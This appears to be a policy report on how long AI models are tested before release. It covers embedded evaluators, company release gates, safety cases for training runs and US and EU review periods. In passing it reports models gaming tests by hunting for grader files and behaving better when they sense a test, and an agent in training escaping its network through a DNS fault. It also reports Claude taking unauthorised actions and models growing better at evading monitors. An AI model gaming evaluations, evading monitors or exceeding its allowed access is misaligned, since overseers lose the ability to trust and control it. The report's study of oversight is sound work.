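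Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. By contrast, in its study of four companies earlier that year, METR reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

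Even evaluators with excellent access can publish too late to influence a release. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out 16 weeks after that date, when Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, though METR may have told Anthropic its conclusions sooner.

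METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used free tokens for the work. Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is less independent. Anthropic pays for its evaluations, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a broad role for Accenture that includes red-teaming and alignment assessments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

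This fits poorly with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, and has promised a proposal on government support by 15 December.

OpenAI began its own pilots in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. METR is to look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Such a review could save time later, because outsiders who have already checked a company's tests don't have to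 repeat all of them for each new model.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, longer than the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but argued that they did not provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Apollo has since said that OpenAI narrowed the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the narrower pilot may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

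So far, embedding has given evaluators better access, but there is little evidence that it has given them more influence over release dates.

### Tests run by AI

AI systems can write test tasks, attack safeguards, mark answers and read transcripts faster than any human team could. UK AISI was using language models to mark answers in 2024. Experts wrote the marking guides, and UK AISI calibrated the models' marks against human scores. It still warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

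AI monitors can greatly reduce the number of transcripts staff must read. METR's monitor cut it by 93% when checking GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating, though nearly half its alarms were false. Missed cases are harder to count, but the monitor would have overlooked about four real ones if it missed cheating as often as it missed METR's artificial examples of deliberate underperformance. That assumption is only a guess. Monitors have probably improved since then, but some models have also become better at evading them.

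Models can also look for signs of automated scoring. Hobbhahn describes models searching for files with names such as "grader.py" during tests and reasoning about what the grader will reward. When researchers suppressed this awareness of being tested, covert harmful behaviour increased. A model may therefore score well on a fast automated test of conduct because it recognises that it is being tested.

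The METR figures cover only flagging transcripts for people to check. They don't measure whether an AI agent could plan an evaluation, notice a faulty task and interpret the results without help. An agent from the same model family as the model under test may also share that model's faults.

### Staged release

A company can keep its launch date but give only selected users access while testing continues. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, so relatively few people had access when SecureBio found that the model's biological safeguards were weak.

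Real use can also produce evidence faster than a test lab. If selected customers give a model 10,000 tasks a day, it completes 30,000 runs in three days. A lab that can do 100 eight-hour runs at a time would need 100 days. The comparison assumes that someone checks the customers' runs and that the public will use the model in the same way. Vetted companies seldom try to build weapons, so a preview without incidents provides little evidence about misuse.

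Each stage is also a release. The first stage needs enough tests to justify it, because selected users can suffer harm or lose control of an agent. Staging does not help once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because anyone can copy them.

### Planning backwards from the tests

A company can estimate how long the final tests will take, add a reserve for repairs, and set the release date by counting forward from the day training actually ends. The other methods are meant to protect a set date, but with this one, if training ends 10 days late, the release is 10 days late too, just as an FDA deadline moves when a drug company applies late.

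The reserve has to be long enough to cover a bad test result, so it shouldn't be set to the average delay. Suppose there is a 40% chance that testers find a serious flaw, and that repairing and retesting the model takes six days. The average delay is 2.4 days, but a reserve of that length would be 3.6 days too short every time testers found a serious flaw.

This method is simple, but it means telling customers and investors a range of dates, or waiting to announce a date. A company can also defeat it by choosing an optimistic estimate that matches the date it wanted.

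### A calendar for an imaginary model

Suppose a company plans to finish training on business day 100 and release the model on day 130. Testing takes 19 days in sequence:

- 4 days to agree terms and get access
- 4 days to adapt the scaffold and check tasks
- 5 days of test runs
- 4 days to read transcripts
- 2 days to report and decide

The remaining 11 days would cover a three-day repair and five more days of test runs. A trial with biologists takes place at the same time and lasts 16 days, including 10 to recruit them.

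The table compares a company that starts testing only when training ends with one that combines the methods above. In both cases, training ends on day 120, 20 days late, and the company keeps its planned release date.

| Business days | Testing starts after training | Combined methods |
|---|---|---|
| 61–80 | Nothing | Agree terms, build tasks, recruit biologists |
| 81–94 | Nothing | First checkpoint: adapt scaffold, screen all areas |
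| 95–120 | Nothing | Second checkpoint: deep hacking tests after a jump in scores, trial with biologists |
| 121–122 | Agree terms and get access | Final model: repeat the screening tests |
| 123–125 | Finish getting access, start on scaffold | Attack the safeguards, test conduct |
| 126–128 | Finish scaffold and task checks | Read transcripts |
| 129–130 | First two of five days of test runs | Report and decide |

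The first company reaches its release date with unread results from two days of test runs, and it has only just finished recruiting the biologists. To complete its tests, it would have to wait until day 139, or day 147 if the tests revealed a flaw that took three days to fix and required a second round of runs.

The second company can make its release decision on day 130 if nothing serious turns up. Suppose its testers find a way around the safeguards on day 125. Engineers fix the flaw by day 128, and testers repeat the attacks, screening and conduct tests by day 131. The company can then decide on day 136, after reading and reporting the results. It could still give the unrepaired version to a few vetted customers on day 130 if the conduct tests were clean and those customers had no reason to exploit the flaw, but the public release would have to wait.

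This schedule is faster, but it doesn't reduce the testers' work. They work for much of the 60 days before training ends, and some of what they learn about the early checkpoints will no longer apply to the final model.

None of these methods removes the last 10 days. Until the final model and its safeguards exist, testers can't attack them together or check whether the model behaves like its checkpoints. They also can't retest a repair until someone has made it. If they found on day 122 that the final model was far better at hacking than the second checkpoint, they would have to restart the deep hacking tests, which took 26 business days the first time. Even a decision on day 136 would then be much too early.

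### Whether faster testing leads to tighter dates

A company that finishes its final tests in 10 days may plan for 10 days next time and then try eight. The time testers saved by preparing carefully would go toward an earlier launch, leaving no reserve for repairs. This has some precedent, since OpenAI cited automation in its response to the Financial Times report of 2025.

Because companies set tight release dates anyway, testers are better off starting early than refusing to, but the time this saves may not go to safety. A company could address this by separating the tests that can be run early on checkpoints from those that need the final model. In its release calendar, it could commit to 10 business days of testing with the final model and six more after any serious repair, however much testing it had done on checkpoints. Better tools could then add more tests within that period but could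 not reduce the number of days.

The company could still shorten its minimum testing time under pressure, so the commitment depends on whether someone has enough power to delay the release. If the company published the dates when testers received the final model, when they finished their work and when it made its release decision, outsiders could at least notice if the minimum began to shrink.

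## What makes an evaluation a gate, and how company gates work

Setting aside days for testing protects the public only if a bad result can stop the model. A gate gives a result that power, and any gate has five parts:

- what it blocks, which may be further training, internal deployment or public release
- the condition for passing
- who decides whether the model has passed
- what exceptions exist
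- the default on expiry, meaning what happens if testing is unfinished when the time runs out

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 15 March, and its safety team finds on 12 March that the model helps with some dangerous requests. If the launch team only has to read the findings, the evaluation is a report. It is a gate if nobody can launch the model until the head of safety confirms that the model refuses at least 99% of a fixed set of such requests.

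Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6 was a report in this sense, because Apollo reached no conclusion and the release went ahead. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o was closer to a gate, because OpenAI would have held back the new version after an alarming result, even though the launch date was fixed.

When tests run late, the outcome depends on whether the model is released or held by default at the deadline. If testers have 10 days but need 13, releasing by default leaves three days of work undone, while holding by default delays the launch by three days. The default also affects the developer's incentive to answer testers' questions quickly. METR waited five days for OpenAI's most important answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A developer loses nothing by answering slowly if its model will be released anyway, but it delays its own launch if the model is held. Holding the model creates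 a risk that testers never finish, so someone needs the authority to declare the evidence sufficient.

### The three companies' frameworks

An early comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's protections were too weak. All three companies have since rewritten their policies.

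| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (2026) | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) |
| What it blocks | Development and deployment, but only while Anthropic has a significant lead | Deployment at the High level; at Critical, unprotected development too | Public release, and large-scale internal use for some risks |
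| Condition for passing | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A safety case that the company finds adequate |
| Who decides | Anthropic | OpenAI's leadership, with a board committee overseeing it | A governance body inside the company |
| Exception | The lead runs out | A rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards | Other developers do not adopt similar protections |
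| Default if the evidence is not ready | Held while the lead lasts | Held | Held |

OpenAI's rules are the easiest to read as a gate. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards to require, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

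OpenAI can still release a model that reaches the Critical level. GPT-6 Astra reached that level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it once it judged the safeguards good enough. That may have been the right decision, but the framework gives no number that an outsider could check it against. The people who decide what counts as "sufficiently" can also be responsible for the launch date.

Google DeepMind's framework lists "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without protections. When a model reaches one, the company writes a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before public release. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

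### When a rival goes first

OpenAI can lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind has a looser version in its framework. It notes that some protections do little good unless most developers adopt them, so its own use of them may depend on what others do.

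Such clauses are based on marginal risk, the harm that one more model adds to what is already possible. If a rival's model will help anyone break into a network, an attacker doesn't need a second one, and strict safeguards on the second mostly inconvenience honest customers. This argument is reasonable for misuse, but it doesn't work for harm that a model causes by its own conduct, because such harm adds up. If two companies' agents each delete a customer's files 10 times a month, customers suffer 20 losses, and neither company can excuse its 10 by pointing to the other's.

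Even for misuse, the clauses allow a company to lower its standards. Suppose its safeguards stop 99% of attacks and a rival releases a model whose safeguards stop 80%. The company could drop to 85% and still meet the requirement to stay ahead of its rival, so the least careful developer determines the minimum standard.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the unilateral commitment in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. If it has a significant lead, Anthropic now plans to delay development and deployment as needed until it has used up the lead or has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. With a two-month lead it would delay for at most two months, and a company in second place would not have to delay under this policy.

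Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stop and others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. OpenAI has made similar arguments. In a June report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared capability thresholds and prove at each one that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's argument that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. The proposal did not specify the exact threshold or what would count as passing, so it is not yet a gate.

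Critics answer that a promise to be careful matters most when rivals are careless. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons. Others doubted that the company would ever slow down. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

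Anthropic paused some training that summer after Claude had taken unauthorised actions. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. Outsiders can therefore learn more about what Anthropic will do from its recent decisions than from its written policy, although decisions are easier to reverse.

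### The hold on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available in April 2026 because it wanted better safeguards against hacking before widely releasing models of this class. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The hold had most of the features of a gate. It blocked general release, made an exception for partners doing defensive work, and had no end date. But according to the model's system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it. An outsider who had read only the policy could not have predicted the hold, and would have had no grounds for complaint if Anthropic had released the model.

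Anthropic held back its strongest model, Mythos Preview, from general sale for about two months. That is easier for a company that is ahead, and Mythos Preview was a large advance in hacking ability. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and UK AISI found that it too was well above the earlier trend. Anthropic could have argued that a rival had already changed the level of risk, but it kept the restriction for several more weeks. This is good evidence that it was willing to lose some business, at least for a while.

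### The holds announced in November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several restraints, including a six-week delay to the start of pretraining for a future model that is months away from reaching customers. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, distinguishes this delay from the other restraints, but news reports often merged them into a six-week delay of the next release.

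| What Anthropic is holding back | What ends the restraint | Announced length |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model | Enough progress on security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Better classifiers against misuse | None |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls | None |
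| Use of each newly trained frontier model in research to improve later models | The passing of time | 14 days |

The release pause is the closest of these to a gate before public release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei also wrote that the pause had pushed back some launches, so a test result did change the schedule. However, Anthropic sets the standard and decides when the classifiers meet it, and nobody outside the company can keep the pause in place.

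The 14-day rule is only a waiting period, so it ends whether or not Anthropic has tested the model.

Pretraining is due to begin in January, and Anthropic will postpone it again if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. The company therefore waits by default, but it has to judge its own progress. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no specific incident caused the delay. Amodei wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its systems and built tightly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft.

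Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He expects Anthropic's continuing smaller-scale research to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that the pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

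The two assessments measure different things. One training run can start six weeks late with almost no effect on the research that improves later models. In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that the stated length of a restraint is a poor guide to its effect.

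The company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading can't show how much the delay will cost. The company was also unusually well placed to afford it because it had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days earlier, a record according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Customers could also still buy Fable 5.2, which was only three weeks old.

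The transfer of staff is harder to dismiss as a gesture, because the people who move can't improve the next model's abilities while they are doing other work. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in the preceding months.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its short-term interests and sometimes doesn't. The release pause will probably be the best test of this so far. OpenAI and Google are still releasing models, and the pause has no end date, so Anthropic gives up more with every week the classifiers fall short. Its written policy no longer requires it to hold back a finished model while a rival sells a better one, so doing that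 would go beyond the policy.

### Safety cases for training runs

A gate before public release comes too late for harm that a model does during training. OpenAI learned this in 2026 and began to build an earlier gate, using safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. In a safety case for a training run, a company might claim that the model can't reach the internet and support this with a description of the network, the results of attempts to break out of it, and evidence that monitors would notice an escape.

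On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

The guidelines cover how the developer trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. After the team has written its case, another employee looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, then review the case. Each can veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. OpenAI was still putting these practices into effect when it published the guidelines.

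A gate is much stricter when any one reviewer can veto than when a majority decides. Suppose a case has a serious flaw and each of three reviewers independently has a 50% chance of objecting to it. At least one objects about 88% of the time (1 − 0.5³), while a majority objects only 50% of the time. The real advantage is smaller because all three read the same document and work for the same company, so their judgements are not independent.

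The guidelines also provide for training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. This is the right default, because the people who would otherwise have to stop the run may be asleep or hoping that the alert is false.

Eight days before the guidelines came out, an agent in training exploited a fault in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The incident shows why the default matters, since one faulty setting would have invalidated a safety case that claimed the model was offline.

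OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. It has since built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If the control fails, frontier models' output stops as well. In August, OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold. These pauses show that the company will interrupt expensive work after something has gone wrong. It is still unknown whether a written argument alone will ever lead a senior leader to veto a run.

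### Checks before internal use

A model becomes more dangerous when it leaves the isolated training environment and staff begin to use it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that internal models may have fewer safeguards than public ones and may be used for AI research. A model with hidden aims could then influence its successors. They recommend testing for such aims before internal use and limiting access to staff who need it. They also propose that a board and a working team oversee these decisions, so that the people who approve internal use are not the ones impatient for the new model.

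OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model enters the next stage. Internal deployment gives a model access to the internet, OpenAI's source code and staff Slack messages, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk.

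Before that step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests look for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of staff work in Codex to see how the new model would have behaved. OpenAI also installs the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses in its public products. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

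These checks are stricter than those in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. The framework covers internal deployment only in some cases, and then only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

A model can pass such a gate and still misbehave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July, during limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks, the company saw failures that its existing tests had not captured. It withdrew access, built new tests from the failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Starting with a few users made the mistake easier to reverse.

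According to the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a fixed 24-hour review of an early version's alignment before allowing wide internal use, the first time it had set aside such a period. A one-day review is long enough to catch frequent misbehaviour, but it would very probably miss behaviour as rare as the workarounds that Anthropic later caught in internal use of Mythos 5.1.

The limit on internal use that Amodei disclosed in November, by contrast, had no announced number of hours after which all staff would get access. Anthropic restricted the model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. This is a greater burden on the company, because its researchers have to wait, without knowing how long, for a tool that would speed up their work.

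## Review periods in law and government schemes

A company can shorten its own testing time whenever a launch date is at risk. A law or government scheme could set a minimum that the company can't change. None of the European and American rules in the table below that are now in effect guarantees a government body a set number of days with a new model before its release, though some of the proposals would. The table also includes a plan for a waiting period before a company's own staff can use a new model, from *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026). A dash means the question doesn't apply.

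| Rule or proposal | Length | When the clock starts | What has to wait | Who decides | Default on expiry | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Start of the evaluation | Release | The developer | Held until the developer finds the risk acceptable | Voluntary, but supports a binding law | In effect |
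| AEF-1 standard | Often at least 20 business days for novel systems | Start of the evaluation | Nothing | — | — | No | Published in 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | None | — | Release, until the developer publishes a report | The developer | — | Yes | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | — | Release, until the developer publishes a report | The developer | — | Yes | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
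| US executive order of 2 June | Up to 30 days | Counted back from release to trusted partners | Nothing | The developer | Released | No | Signed |
| Warner's Senate bill | 45 days | Counted back from release | Release | Unclear | Unclear | Would be | Blocked on 29 September |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A limit set by Congress | Unclear | Release | The developer | Released | Would be | Proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | "Sufficient" time | — | Later releases, after a violation | An agency, possibly through a court | — | Would be | Proposal |
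| annawang's waiting period | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | When the developer registers a checkpoint | Internal use | Lawmakers, with an auditor for emergencies | Use allowed | Would be | Proposal |
| Amodei's waiting period | 60–90 days at first | End of training | Use in building the next model | Lawmakers | Use allowed | Would be | Proposal; Anthropic observes 14 days |

Some of these periods are in business days and others in calendar days. The European period of 20 business days is four weeks, almost the same as the American 30 days. Forty-five calendar days contain about 32 business days. In the earlier hypothetical example, testing that began after training took 19 business days if the model had no serious flaw, and 27 if it needed a three-day repair. A 30-day review would be long enough for the tests but not the repair, and a 45-day review would be long enough for both.

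### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Those with the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce any risk of large-scale harm. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, and following it. A company that doesn't sign must convince the European Commission by other means that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused.

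In the passage Chen quotes, the code calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The word "most" allows shorter tests. An automated benchmark that runs in two days doesn't need four weeks, but a developer would find it harder to defend spending only three working days on a study of sabotage.

Under the code, the developer judges whether the risks are acceptable and releases the model only if they are. Nobody outside the company has to approve the release. The developer sends its report on the model to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 business days later, so the regulator has no review period of its own.

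Under the act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. All the testing times in the earlier table are for models released before that date, so they can't show whether the threat of a fine makes companies allow more time. The Commission would find it hard to fine a company for short testing alone, because the 20 days appear in the code and not in the act.

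AEF-1 gives the same number for a narrower case. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, published this voluntary standard in 2025. As quoted by Chen, it describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for assessing "substantially novel systems". A small update would not need as long. Testers can cite the standard when they negotiate with a developer, but the developer doesn't have to agree.

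### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a report by the day of deployment but doesn't specify how long testing should take. A company could comply by testing for two days and reporting this accurately.

The law could still make testing time enforceable indirectly, because large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company promised in its framework 10 business days of testing with the final model but released the model after six, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A company can avoid this risk by not promising a specific number of days. It can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and explain the change.

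New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to judge for themselves, before release, whether a model posed such a risk. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act much closer to California's law.

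### The 30 days in the US executive order

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing certain models before release. Developers in the scheme let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. These partners might include operators of critical infrastructure, which could use early access to strengthen their defences.

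A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump declined to sign a version of the order on 21 May. The 30 days in the signed order were fewer than some in the industry had expected, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported.

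Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could give the government access for only three days and still comply with the order. A developer could also give no access. The order rules out reading its provisions on frontier models as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It therefore lets the government examine a model if the developer agrees, but gives it no power to delay the model's release.

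The scheme covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the US National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. A company that learns late that its model qualifies must either delay its partner release or give the government less time.

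Ropes & Gray also expects that a voluntary scheme with many participants could become a standard that companies feel obliged to meet. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them, which suggests that this was already happening. If US testing took the full 30 days and UK AISI then needed two weeks, the two reviews would take 44 days.

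On 29 September, the White House issued its Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei writes that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Such evaluators depend less on a review period, but without a power to hold back the model's release, their findings are only advice.

### The restrictions of June 2026

The US government also intervened in two releases that June. In the better-documented case, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on a limited basis on 26 June, at the government's request and 13 days before publishing the full system card. The government needed no legal authority to make the request, which came more than a month before the new voluntary scheme was due. OpenAI could have refused, at least in principle, but a company that sells to the government and wants its goodwill has good reason to agree.

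The government appears to have used a stronger tool with Anthropic's Claude Fable. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* says the government placed export controls on the model to delay its deployment. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, mentions a period when Fable was "rolled back". Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so the controls probably interrupted a release already under way. Both commentators mention the case only in passing, so it is less certain than the GPT-5.6 case.

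Export controls usually allow the Commerce Department to require a licence before sensitive technology goes to another country or to a foreign national. A company that sells a model over the internet can't easily tell which of its users are foreign nationals, so an export rule can hold up the whole release. The June order creates no licensing requirement of its own, but it doesn't prevent this, because it leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact.

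Developers can plan for a review period because they know its length in advance. They can't plan as easily for an intervention that comes after a company has set its launch date or released the model. Such an intervention also doesn't guarantee that testers will have as much time with the next model.

### Bills in Congress

The Senate came closest to considering a fixed review period on 29 September 2026, when Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice chair of its intelligence committee, asked it to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. The bill would give reviewers access to a model 45 days before release. A unanimous consent request fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

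The bill never came to a vote, so Cruz's objection doesn't show how much support it had. Warner promised to keep pushing for it, but he expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not become law by then, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

At the current pace of releases, a 45-day review of one model would overlap with the release of the next. A company that released a new version every two weeks would have three or four versions under review at any time, unless the rule exempted small updates. The developer would also have to leave the model unchanged for 45 days, or the reviewers' results would apply to an older checkpoint. Engineers often improve a model's safeguards in the last weeks before release, so a strict freeze could prevent useful repairs. A rule could allow such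 repairs and require testers to repeat only the tests that the repairs affect.

Another group of senators was discussing a law based on a duty of care, which is an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under one version, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking such steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the negotiators also considered a role for the federal courts. They wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and their draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

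A duty of care does not require a fixed number of days of testing. Three days might be reasonable for a cheaper version of a known model and unreasonable for one that is much better at hacking than its predecessor. But nobody knows exactly how much testing is enough until an official or a court decides, and by then the model may be in use. Giving officials the power to block releases would partly solve this problem if they had time to use it before the release.

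By 29 September, these talks had stalled too. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election. At the end of November, Amodei was still offering an "early outline" of possible legislation. His five principles include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development.

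In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article also reports one safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, estimates that the draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget.

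### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which shares its title with Khan's commentary on it, came out on the same day as the executive order. OpenAI proposed that Congress require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. Congress would set a time limit for the evaluation, and clear thresholds would determine when a later version needed another one. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

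Developers would have to submit their models to CAISI for evaluation. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it failed to finish an evaluation in time because it was short of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

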